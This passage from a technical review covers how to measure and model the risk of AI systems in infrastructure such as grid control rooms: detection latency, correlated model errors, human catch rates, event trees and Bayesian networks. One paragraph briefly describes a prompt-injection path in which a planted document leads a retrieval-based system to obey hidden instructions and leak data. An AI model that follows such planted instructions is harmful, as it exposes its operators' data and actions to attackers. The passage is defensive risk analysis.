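- Incident response requires plans for isolating a model, preserving its prompts and outputs as evidence, and running the plant without it.

Of the five measures, only latency has an obvious unit. The review sets no threshold for any of them, so an operator still has to decide how many minutes of latency are acceptable.

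### Seven steps, one deadline

Thapa and colleagues divide the time from detection to containment into detection, validation of the alert, interpretation, escalation, approval, action and confirmation. Tests of detectors usually cover only the first step.

In a hypothetical waterworks, an AI controller starts adding too much chlorine. Treated water spends 40 minutes in a tank before it enters the mains, so staff have that long to close the outlet. They can buy one of two detectors. One reacts within five seconds but raises 12 alarms an hour, nearly all false. The other takes four minutes but raises only three alarms an hour, and it identifies the pump and the suspicious reading.

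One operator checks the alarms and takes four minutes over each on average. If alarms arrive at random and checking times vary, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator gets to a new alarm:

wait = (a ÷ c) ÷ (c − a)

Here *a* is the number of alarms per hour and *c* is the number the operator can check per hour, which is 15. The wait is 16 minutes with the fast detector and one minute with the slow one. The other times in the table are invented.

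| Step | Fast, noisy detector | Slow, precise detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 seconds | 4 min |
| Validation, including the wait | 20 min | 5 min |
| Interpretation | 10 min | 4 min |
| Escalation | 5 min | 5 min |
| Approval | 5 min | 5 min |
| Action | 3 min | 3 min |
| Confirmation | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total | 48 min | 31 min |

With the fast detector, staff close the outlet after 43 minutes, when overdosed water is already in the mains. With the slow one, they close it after 26 minutes and confirm the closure by minute 31, which leaves nine minutes to try something else if the valve has stuck. If the fast detector became slightly noisier and raised 14 alarms an hour, the average wait would rise from 16 to 56 minutes.

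*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff in the security operations centres that watch for cyberattacks, describes analysts who spend much of their time checking false alarms by hand, which makes them more likely to overlook real threats. Some now give part of this validation work to language models, and their worry shifts to missing attacks because they rely on the model too much. Automating validation can therefore shorten the average latency while increasing the number of failures that nobody contains.

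An average would hide those failures, and it can also hide slow responses. If five drills take 20, 22, 25, 28 and 60 minutes, the average is 31 minutes, but one drill in five misses the 40-minute deadline. The share of events that staff contain in time is a better measure. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) uses a similar measure for a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid one another. The system issued 93.5 per cent of its advisories at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict. That figure covers only the start of the process, because a crew must still interpret the advice, accept it and manoeuvre.

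Latency is harder to measure in real incidents than in drills because it is counted from when the unsafe behaviour begins, which an investigator may have to work out from logs weeks later. If staff never notice a failure, it has no latency to record, and leaving it out makes the average look better than it is.

Some physical processes move too fast for people to respond. A short circuit can damage equipment in a fraction of a second, so grids use relays to respond automatically. An operator could also let a detector shut down a misbehaving AI controller without human approval. That would remove most of the steps in the table, but every false alarm would interrupt the plant. With 12 alarms an hour, the waterworks would hardly run. Automatic containment therefore suits cases where the detector is precise or the fallback causes little disruption, such as returning a pump to a fixed speed.

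### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often protect a plant with two channels, either of which can protect it alone. If each channel fails on 1 per cent of demands and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 per cent. But both can fail together more often than that if they share a power supply, a design fault or a technician who calibrated both wrongly.

The usual way to account for this is the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508. It divides each channel's failures into independent ones and common-cause ones that disable every channel at once. The beta factor (β) is the common-cause share. If *p* is the failure probability of one channel, then approximately:

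chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1 per cent and β = 10 per cent, the shared failures contribute 0.1 per cent and the coincidences 0.0081 per cent. The total is about 0.11 per cent, 11 times the figure for independent channels. A third channel would hardly help, because the shared failures would disable it too and keep the total from falling below 0.1 per cent.

| Beta factor | Both channels fail | Where the value applies |
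|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | Fully independent channels |
| 1% | 0.02% | Well-designed redundant equipment, low end |
| 10% | 0.11% | Well-designed redundant equipment, high end |
| 30% | 0.30% | Worst score in a method for nuclear control systems |
| 100% | 1% | Two copies of one model with the same input |

The nuclear method appears in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022). Engineers grade a system on eight factors, add up the points and divide by 51,000 to get a beta factor, which ranges from 0.001 for the best grades to 0.3 for the worst. Such scoring is popular partly because direct evidence is scarce. As *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out, engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together. Under the rule for failure-free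 tests, an engineer would need about 2,800 demands without a joint failure to support the 0.11 per cent figure.

Two copies of the same AI model fall outside the range these methods cover. If the model has no built-in randomness and both copies read the same sensor, they make every error together, so the second copy helps if one computer breaks down but adds no protection against a wrong answer. Separate sensors would lower the beta factor for errors caused by bad readings, but not for errors on patterns the model always misjudges.

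Separate companies that use the same AI model can fail at the same time. Suppose ten utilities each use an assistant that gives a wrong recommendation in 1 per cent of heatwaves. If their errors are independent, at least one utility gets a wrong recommendation in about 10 per cent of heatwaves, but all ten almost never get one at once. If they share a model that errs for all of them together, all ten get a wrong recommendation in 1 per cent of heatwaves and none does in the rest. The average number of wrong recommendations is the same in both cases, but the shared model is more dangerous because utilities normally rely on their neighbours for spare power and repair crews, and in a shared failure the neighbours are in trouble too.

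Real cases lie between these extremes, and the beta factor handles them badly because it assumes that a common cause disables the whole group. The related alpha-factor model separately estimates the share of failures that affect exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. An analyst could use it to distinguish a faulty update that reaches three utilities from one that reaches all ten, but no one has the necessary data.

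### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A utility might try to avoid shared failures by buying its backup assistant from another company. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how strongly models' errors were correlated on exam-style questions. For 15 models answering hard multiple-choice questions, the average correlation was 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different companies. The gap was wider on an easier mix of questions (0.53 versus 0.46).

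For two channels with the same failure probability *p* and a correlation of *r* between their failures:

chance that both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two assistants each fail 1 per cent of the time, both fail together 0.41 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.40 and 0.39 per cent at 0.38, so changing supplier would barely matter. Both results correspond to a beta factor of about 0.4, which is worse than the worst score in the nuclear method. These figures are rough because models fail far more than 1 per cent of the time on these questions, and the correlation could differ for rare errors.

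Adding more models helps less than pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2 per cent). With so few such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, but a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 per cent. Chen labels this rate β, but it is a share of all the problems, whereas the beta factor is a share of only those that a given model gets wrong.

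A vote among models cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong, and it can fail even when some are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

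That kind of agreement also defeats a simpler safeguard, in which a plant runs two models and calls an operator if they disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In those cases, the plant would not call an operator. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so replacing both models with better ones would reduce errors but could make the remaining ones harder to detect.

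The correlation can be even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

None of these studies used infrastructure tasks, and some of the models are old. Mistakes in the answer keys could also inflate the results, because a wrong key makes every good model appear to fail on the same question. Still, the studies agree enough that an operator should not treat two language models as independent without testing them on its own tasks. A backup that works in a different way, such as a conventional power-flow calculation or a mechanical relief valve, is less likely to share a language model's errors.

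### What supplier concentration adds

Economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the companies' squared market shares, in per cent. Four suppliers with 25 per cent each give an index of 2,500, one supplier with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each give 5,200, and a monopoly gives 10,000.

If the shares are measured by number of operators, dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two operators picked at random have the same supplier. That chance is 25 per cent in the first market and 52 per cent in the second. The largest share is the maximum proportion of operators that one supplier's bankruptcy, cloud outage or faulty update can directly affect. Regulators can calculate both figures from contracts, without testing any models.

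The index can miss dependence further up the supply chain. If all four equal suppliers build their products on one company's language model, the index is 2,500 for products and 10,000 for underlying models. Thapa and colleagues warn that operators can also share a code library, a document collection or an update channel, and that tools for listing such components are still immature. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

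Market share also does not reflect what operators use a product for. A supplier with 70 per cent of the market for billing assistants matters less to safety than one with 10 per cent of the market for software that controls pumps. A low market concentration index is therefore evidence against shared failure from the loss of a supplier, but weak evidence that different products will give different answers.

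### Measuring human oversight

A person who reviews an AI system's recommendations is also a barrier between an error and its consequences. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) assesses human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The most direct measure of an individual reviewer is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects in time. If a system makes 100 wrong recommendations a year and staff catch 90 per cent, ten get through. An operator also has to count the correct recommendations that staff reject, because someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

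*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
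|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They may have rejected the wrong suggestion somewhat more often than that, since a radiologist could reject it and then choose another wrong rating.

The worked example for the grid assistant assumed that operators follow 10 per cent of bad recommendations. If they followed 54.5 per cent, the highest share consistent with the very experienced radiologists' results, the expected loss would rise from $127,000 a year to about $690,000. But reading mammograms is a different task from reviewing switching plans, and other experiments give much lower figures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general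 public, and found that 9.0 per cent of one and 3.9 per cent of the other followed incorrect AI advice. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests one reason for such differences. It found that over-reliance was much weaker or absent in most studies that gave experts a task from their own work.

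There is very little evidence from grid control rooms. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested a tool that recommends how to relieve overloads. The simulated control room was realistic, but there was only one participant. He often disregarded the tool, partly because its advice differed from normal operating practice. It also identified equipment by bus number, while operators think in substation names. He performed about the same with and without it. A catch rate from this trial would have looked good only because he made little use of the tool.

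Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations did little to help 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses catch AI errors. Participants rated how worried they were about ten patients. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most misleading ones worsened it by more than 100 per cent. The explanations, which were notes highlighting the relevant patient data, had very little effect once participants had seen the prediction. An operator who wants to meet Thapa and colleagues' criterion on explainability should therefore test whether explanations change decisions, not just whether staff like them.

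AI advice can help people even when they are short of time. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency clinicians a limited time to decide on treatment for simulated patients. The clinicians made more correct decisions with AI information and recommendations than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that time pressure did appear to make the effects of over-reliance worse, though not more frequent over-reliance itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

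Accuracy scores are a poor guide to how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 1,000 decisions a day and four minutes per review, the difference is more than six hours of work a day. A control room without that much staff time would have to review fewer decisions or spend less time on each.

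Human review can also fail for the same reason as the AI. If an attacker has altered the manual that a grid assistant relies on, an operator who checks the recommendation against the same manual will find a match. A catch rate measured with random errors would then far overstate how often operators catch such errors. The operator needs a separate source, such as a paper copy or a colleague at the substation.

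A utility can measure how often its staff catch AI mistakes by secretly adding mistakes to the AI's advice and recording whether staff notice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls these tests reliance drills. In a control room, they should run in a simulator or with a check that stops a mistaken action before it takes effect. The mistakes also have to be plausible, like one in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a flight-simulator study with 32 professional pilots. After Hamburg airport closed, the system recommended diverting to Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for other diverted aircraft that might fill it.

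Drills produce small samples. If staff catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for their catch rate runs from about 68 to 99 per cent, so between 1 and 32 of every 100 bad recommendations could go unnoticed. Frequent drills would narrow that range but also teach staff to expect mistakes, so staff might catch a smaller share of errors in a control room where the assistant has been right for months than they did in the drills.

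## Combining the measurements into a level of risk

In October 2023 an executive order gave the US sector risk management agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. GAO checked them against six activities it considers the foundation of a risk assessment, and reported in December 2024 that none had fully covered all six.

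| Activity | Assessments that fully covered it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify safeguards | 16 |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 |

To identify risks fully, an agency had to describe the threat, the vulnerability, the likelihood and the impact. Only one assessment gave a likelihood, and it lacked at least one of the other three. None measured both likelihood and impact, so none arrived at a level of risk. Ten of the assessments did not try to match safeguards to risks. Such an agency may know that kill switches and backup systems exist, but it has no basis for deciding which to pay for first.

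The agencies blamed the short deadline, rapid change in how their sectors used AI, and a lack of data. GAO also blamed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose template had left out likelihood, the level of risk, and which safeguards addressed which risks. DHS revised the template in August 2024, but the new version still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS fix the remaining gaps quickly. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

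In February 2026, the recommendation was still open, and the estimated completion date had moved to 31 March 2027. According to GAO, DHS explained that the government had paused its national policy on infrastructure security for a review, and that it did not expect final guidance before June 2026.

A better template may not be enough. GAO defines likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability, which suits attacks better than accidental failures, such as a forecasting model going wrong in a heatwave. An agency could estimate that probability and still know nothing about accidental failures. It would also need a method for turning its estimates into a level of risk.

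### An event tree for a grid control room

Many risk engineers use the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) presents risk under this definition as a set of triplets, each made up of an accident scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An event tree is one way to produce these triplets. It starts with an event and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

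Suppose an AI adviser monitors a power grid and warns operators when conditions are dangerous, meaning that the loss of one particular line would cut off customers. All the values below are illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative value | Resulting frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous condition arises | 20 a year | 20 |
| The adviser treats it as safe | 0.05 | 1 |
| The operator misses it too | 0.2 | 0.2 |
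| The triggering outage follows | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The result is 0.002 events a year, or one every 500 years. If each event leaves 5,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand unmet, the expected loss is 10 MWh a year.

Each probability depends on the steps before it. The 0.2 is the operator's miss rate for conditions that the adviser has already treated as safe. Those conditions are probably harder to spot than most, and the operator is looking at a reassuring screen, so a miss rate from a control room without the adviser would be the wrong input.

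A utility could estimate the first and last values from its own records. Under the rule for failure-free tests, 59 varied dangerous conditions without a miss would support the adviser's 0.05. The operator's miss rate is much harder to pin down. In the experiments on human oversight, people's error rates after wrong AI advice ranged from about 4 to 80 per cent. A similar range for the grid operator changes the result by a factor of 16:

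| Operator's miss rate | Frequency of events | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Once in 2,000 years | 2.5 MWh a year |
| 0.2 | Once in 500 years | 10 MWh a year |
| 0.8 | Once in 125 years | 40 MWh a year |

The calculation also leaves out a path, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. The adviser correctly warns of the other 19 dangerous conditions each year, but an operator may ignore a warning. If operators ignore 1 per cent of these warnings, they ignore 0.19 a year, and the triggering outage follows 0.0019 times a year. That adds 9.5 MWh a year and brings the total to 19.5 MWh.

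### Rare large losses

An expected loss of 10 MWh a year is a long-run average. If the events that cause it happen once every 500 years on average, most years have no loss and the rare year with an event has a far larger one. The chance of an event at a given control room is about 6 per cent over 30 years.

The 5,000 MWh per event is also an average. For example, the loss could be 1,000 MWh in 90 per cent of events, 10,000 MWh in 9 per cent, and 320,000 MWh in the 1 per cent that turn into a regional blackout.

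| Size of event | Frequency | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MWh | Once in about 560 years | 1.8 MWh a year |
| 10,000 MWh | Once in about 5,600 years | 1.8 MWh a year |
| 320,000 MWh | Once in 50,000 years | 6.4 MWh a year |

Nearly two-thirds of the expected loss comes from an event that nobody at the utility is likely to see. If the analyst left it out because the records contained no example, the estimate would fall from 10 to 3.6 MWh a year. Publishing the frequency of each size of event alongside the average would show readers how much the average depends on the rarest one.

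### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a colour to each combination of likelihood and severity. A matrix for lost electricity might look like this:

| Frequency | Below 100 MWh | 100 to 10,000 MWh | Above 10,000 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Once in 100 years to once a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
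| Less than once in 100 years | Green | Green | Yellow |

The conditions that the grid adviser misses are rated green, with a loss of 5,000 MWh once in 500 years. The rating stays green whether the operator also misses 5 per cent or 80 per cent of them, so a manager relying on the colour would see no benefit from better training. A fault that costs 120 MWh once in 80 years is rated yellow, although its expected loss is only 1.5 MWh a year.

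Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, calls such matrices ineffective and objects to rules that require AI engineers to use them, since these engineers already work with numerical measures. He cites Louis Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which defines a matrix as weakly consistent if every risk in its top category is quantitatively larger than every risk in its bottom one.

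The matrix above meets the condition, because every red risk has an expected loss above 100 MWh a year and every green risk has one below that. But the condition doesn't cover yellow risks, and the central cell alone ranges from 1 to 10,000 MWh a year. A small change in the colours can also make the matrix fail the condition. If a cautious designer made the bottom-right cell red because its events are so large, an event of 20,000 MWh once in 10,000 years would be red with an expected loss of 2 MWh a year, while the adviser's risk, with an expected loss of 10 MWh a year, would stay green.

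Matrices need little data, and people without statistical training can use them. When nobody knows the true likelihood, broad bands can also represent that uncertainty better than a precise number. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue similarly for estimating the likelihood and severity of new AI risks in bands that may each span an order of magnitude. Aviation regulators also use classes successfully, by setting a separate permitted frequency for each severity class.

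These are good arguments for bands with numerical boundaries and for using a matrix to decide which risks deserve a proper calculation. They don't justify using colours to compare two safeguards or to add up risks. Still, even a matrix would have been progress for the agencies that GAO audited, because filling one in requires estimating a likelihood.

### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted for AI

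In a conventional probabilistic risk assessment, engineers combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Neural networks can't easily be divided into parts with their own failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment divide the analysis into four categories: what the system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society or nature it could harm.

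An assessor imagines each characteristic in turn at the highest plausible level for that system, holding the others fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. The assessor considers harm from competence as well as incompetence. An AI that advises grid operators might overlook an overloaded line, or be so good at cutting costs that it leaves the grid with too little reserve.

The assessor then traces each path to harm, forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. In one published example, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI system searches. The system retrieves it during a routine query, follows the instructions hidden inside and forwards sensitive data. A corrupted manual could lead a grid assistant to an unsafe switching action in much the same way.

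Finally, the assessor assigns each path to bands of severity and likelihood and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the underlying scale as a ten-level risk matrix and give the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

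This formula fits attacks but not accidents, because an accident involves no misuse. To apply it to the grid adviser, an analyst would have to replace the middle term with the probability of an error, and the result would be an ordinary event tree again.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, and Murray and colleagues warn that the resulting choice of scenarios could be overwhelming. A utility could use the method to look for missing paths, such as the ignored warnings. The method would be less useful for checking whether a training course had worked, because an improvement from 8 to 4 MWh a year might not move the risk into a different band.

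### Bayesian networks

The event tree used average probabilities, but the same storm can create a dangerous condition, make the adviser less reliable, distract the operator and bring down a line. A Bayesian network can represent these shared effects. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. In the next example, the weather influences every step, but the averages over the year's 20 dangerous conditions are the same as in the event tree.

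| Illustrative input | Storm | Calm weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conditions a year | 4 | 16 | |
| Adviser treats the condition as safe | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Operator misses it too | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Triggering outage follows | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Storms now cause about 0.0171 events a year and calm weather causes 0.00006. Together they cause one event every 58 years instead of one every 500, and the expected loss rises from 10 to 86 MWh a year. The increase is entirely due to the failures tending to happen together.

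Analysts can also update a Bayesian network with new evidence. Suppose, in the original example without the weather, that an analyst considers operator miss rates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely. The expected loss is then 17.5 MWh a year. Staff then miss the hidden mistake in two of ten drills. The probability that the true rate is 0.2 rises to about 80 per cent, the probability that it is 0.8 falls to about 1 in 5,000, and the expected loss drops to 8.5 MWh a year. Ten drills are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but here they nearly rule out the highest of the three rates.

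Jackson and colleagues describe a network that some of them had proposed earlier for assessing AI-enabled cyber threats. It is meant to estimate whether a threat has reached a level at which someone should act, such as by ordering an audit or pausing a model's release. It includes defences as well as attackers' abilities.

A standard network can't represent feedback, such as operators who catch an error, trust the adviser less and then catch more errors. The tables also grow so quickly that a variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to guess most of them. The storm example needed only two columns, but a utility would struggle to fill even those, because four dangerous conditions a year provide very little data on storms.

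### SaferAI's six steps

The research organisation SaferAI uses a Bayesian network as the last stage of a longer method, which Murray and colleagues set out in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their example categories give 560 combinations, which they cut down by looking at past incidents and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that every stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage.
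3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually its scores on benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each quantity.
6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation on the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of annual losses.

The output can support a statement such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Murray and colleagues have tested the method most thoroughly on cyberattacks that use AI. To check one expert reviewer, they sent him 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the fact that one reviewer spotted planted errors doesn't show that the remaining estimates were right.

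Although cyberattacks that use AI are a different problem from failures of AI inside a plant, the third step is still useful for such failures because it requires the analyst to estimate the risk without AI. Suppose the grid operators would miss 4 per cent of dangerous conditions without the adviser. The expected loss would be 20 × 0.04 × 0.01 × 5,000, or 40 MWh a year. With the adviser it is 19.5 MWh, including the ignored warnings, so the adviser roughly halves the loss. But if operators trust the adviser so much that they miss 80 per cent of the dangerous conditions it treats as safe, the loss is 49.5 MWh, and the utility would be better off without it.

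The method may take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues also tried replacing them with language models. That would be risky for a utility assessing an adviser built on a language model, because the model making the estimates might miss the same problems as the adviser.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model doesn't account for the likelihood that more people will attack if attacks become more successful. The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average loss rather than the full spread of losses, so the method probably underestimates risk where a few disasters cause most of the losses. There are also few real incidents to check the results against.

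### A term for people and organisations

Flehmig and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, argue that standard risk equations make it too easy to overlook how people, technology and organisations interact. They add a term for socio-technical alignment (STA):

R = STA × {⟨scenario, likelihood, consequences⟩}

STA ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value below 1 indicates that the AI system, its operators and the organisation work well together, which reduces the risk, while a value above 1 indicates a mismatch that increases it. Assessors would base the value on the system's transparency, the operators' competence and trust in the system, and the strength of the organisation's safety culture and training.

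The demonstration is set in a control room for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaked hydrogen will exceed the lower flammability limit in 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues compare a basic design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its inputs. They point out that these additions, which would normally count as reducing risk in a conventional analysis, also make the system more complicated, and that poorly explained monitoring could confuse operators.

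The same thing could happen with the grid adviser. Suppose a monitor halves the adviser's miss rate to 0.025 but produces so many confusing messages that operators ignore 3 per cent of correct warnings instead of 1 per cent. The loss from missed conditions falls from 10 to 5 MWh a year, but the loss from ignored warnings rises from 9.5 to about 29 MWh, so the monitor increases the total loss from 19.5 to about 34 MWh.

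An ordinary event tree was enough to show this, which weakens the case for a separate term. STA could also count the same problem twice, since poor training already raises the operator's miss rate. If analysts use STA as a multiplier, it can at most double the risk, whereas varying the operator miss rate across its plausible range changed the loss from missed conditions by a factor of 16. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the standard equation can include these influences but worry that analysts will neglect them when using it. They don't specify how to combine the three ratings into one value, and they state that their case study is not a formal validation. For now, STA is more useful for reminding analysts what to examine than for calculating risk.

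| Method | Inputs | Output | Demonstration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | Likelihood and severity classes | Colour or rank | Aviation's severity classes are similar | Can rank a small risk above a larger one |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Test results, expert judgement, system characteristics | Banded risk levels | Workbook and example paths | Breadth at the expense of depth |
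| Bayesian network | Variables, links, conditional probabilities | Probabilities that analysts can update | Proposed model of AI-enabled cyber threats | Needs many probabilities that nobody has measured |
| SaferAI's six steps | Scenarios, past incidents, benchmark scores, expert estimates | Distribution of annual losses | Cyberattacks that use AI | Few real outcomes to check against |
| Socio-technical alignment | Ratings of technology, staff and organisation | Factor of up to 2 | Two designs for a hydrogen control room | No set formula or formal validation |

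### False precision

Several of these methods produce numbers that look more exact than their inputs. Jackson and colleagues examined this problem in a 2026 paper that drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper covers catastrophic misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some forms of loss of control. It does not cover routine infrastructure failures, so its conclusions apply only partly to a grid adviser.

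Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building when data are poor. Extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy and make the result very sensitive to guesses. It also creates more relationships to estimate, because going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45. Most current models assume that there are no correlations, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. In the storm example, that assumption made the answer too low by a factor of almost nine, even though every average in the event tree was correct.

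Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast is easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modelers have to explain why, whereas a forecast of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any outcome.

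A model can also guide decisions when its total is unreliable. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may disagree about the size of a loss but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. In the grid example, however, the best safeguard depends on how often operators miss conditions that the adviser wrongly treats as safe. If they miss 5 per cent, ignored warnings cause most of the loss, and the utility should first find out why staff distrust the adviser. If they miss 80 per cent, the adviser's own errors matter far more. The priorities switch at a miss rate of 19 per cent. The model can't yet identify the best safeguard, but it shows that the utility should run drills before buying one.

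The benefit of stating the assumptions seems to outweigh the harm of false precision, as long as the estimate is reported with its range. The harm comes from comparing a single number with a limit. If the utility's limit were 20 MWh a year, the central estimate of 19.5 would pass, even though the estimates run from 12 to 49.5 depending on the operator miss rate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that decisions about limits may need cautious, upper-end estimates, while rougher ones may be enough for setting priorities.

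A cautious estimate gives a utility more to prepare for, since it has to plan for 49.5 MWh if it can't rule that figure out. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open area of research, partly because it could reduce the need for large safety margins.

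A utility could not directly check a prediction of one event every 500 years, but it could check several of the inputs. For example, the grid adviser would face about 100 dangerous conditions in five years and miss about five, enough for a rough check of its miss rate. This gives infrastructure operators an advantage over people who model catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues recommend similar partial validation for their own field, where nobody can check a forecast against the disasters they consider because those disasters have never happened.

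They also suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and revising the model when something important changes, not only on a fixed schedule. For the grid adviser, the 0.05 would need rechecking after a software update, and a new transmission line could change the 20.

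## Why sectors describe the same AI risk differently

A risk manager, a security analyst, a lawyer and a safety engineer may each use a different official definition of risk. So even if a utility knew every probability in the grid adviser's event tree exactly, some of them might not accept the result as a measure of risk.

### Definitions of risk

| Source | Risk is | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management | The "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Gains and losses against any goal the organisation has |
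| NIST guidance on cybersecurity | The extent to which an event threatens an organisation, judged by likelihood and impact | Damage to operations, assets, people, other organisations or the country |
| NIST guidance on AI | The probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences | Benefits as well as harms |
| EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Mainly harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
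| IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard | The probability of harm combined with its severity | Injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment |

The last two definitions are the same formula in nearly the same words, and NIST's AI definition is close to them. Most of the practical difference between them comes from the right-hand column.

In the earlier example, the adviser cut the grid's expected unmet demand from 40 to 19.5 megawatt-hours a year. A risk manager who follows ISO 31000 can record that as a favourable effect. A safety engineer can't use either figure, because unmet demand is neither an injury nor damage. The engineer would have to estimate how often an outage hurts someone. The adviser's event tree gave 0.0039 outages a year. If one in 20 of them killed a person, the engineer would estimate one death in about 5,100 years.

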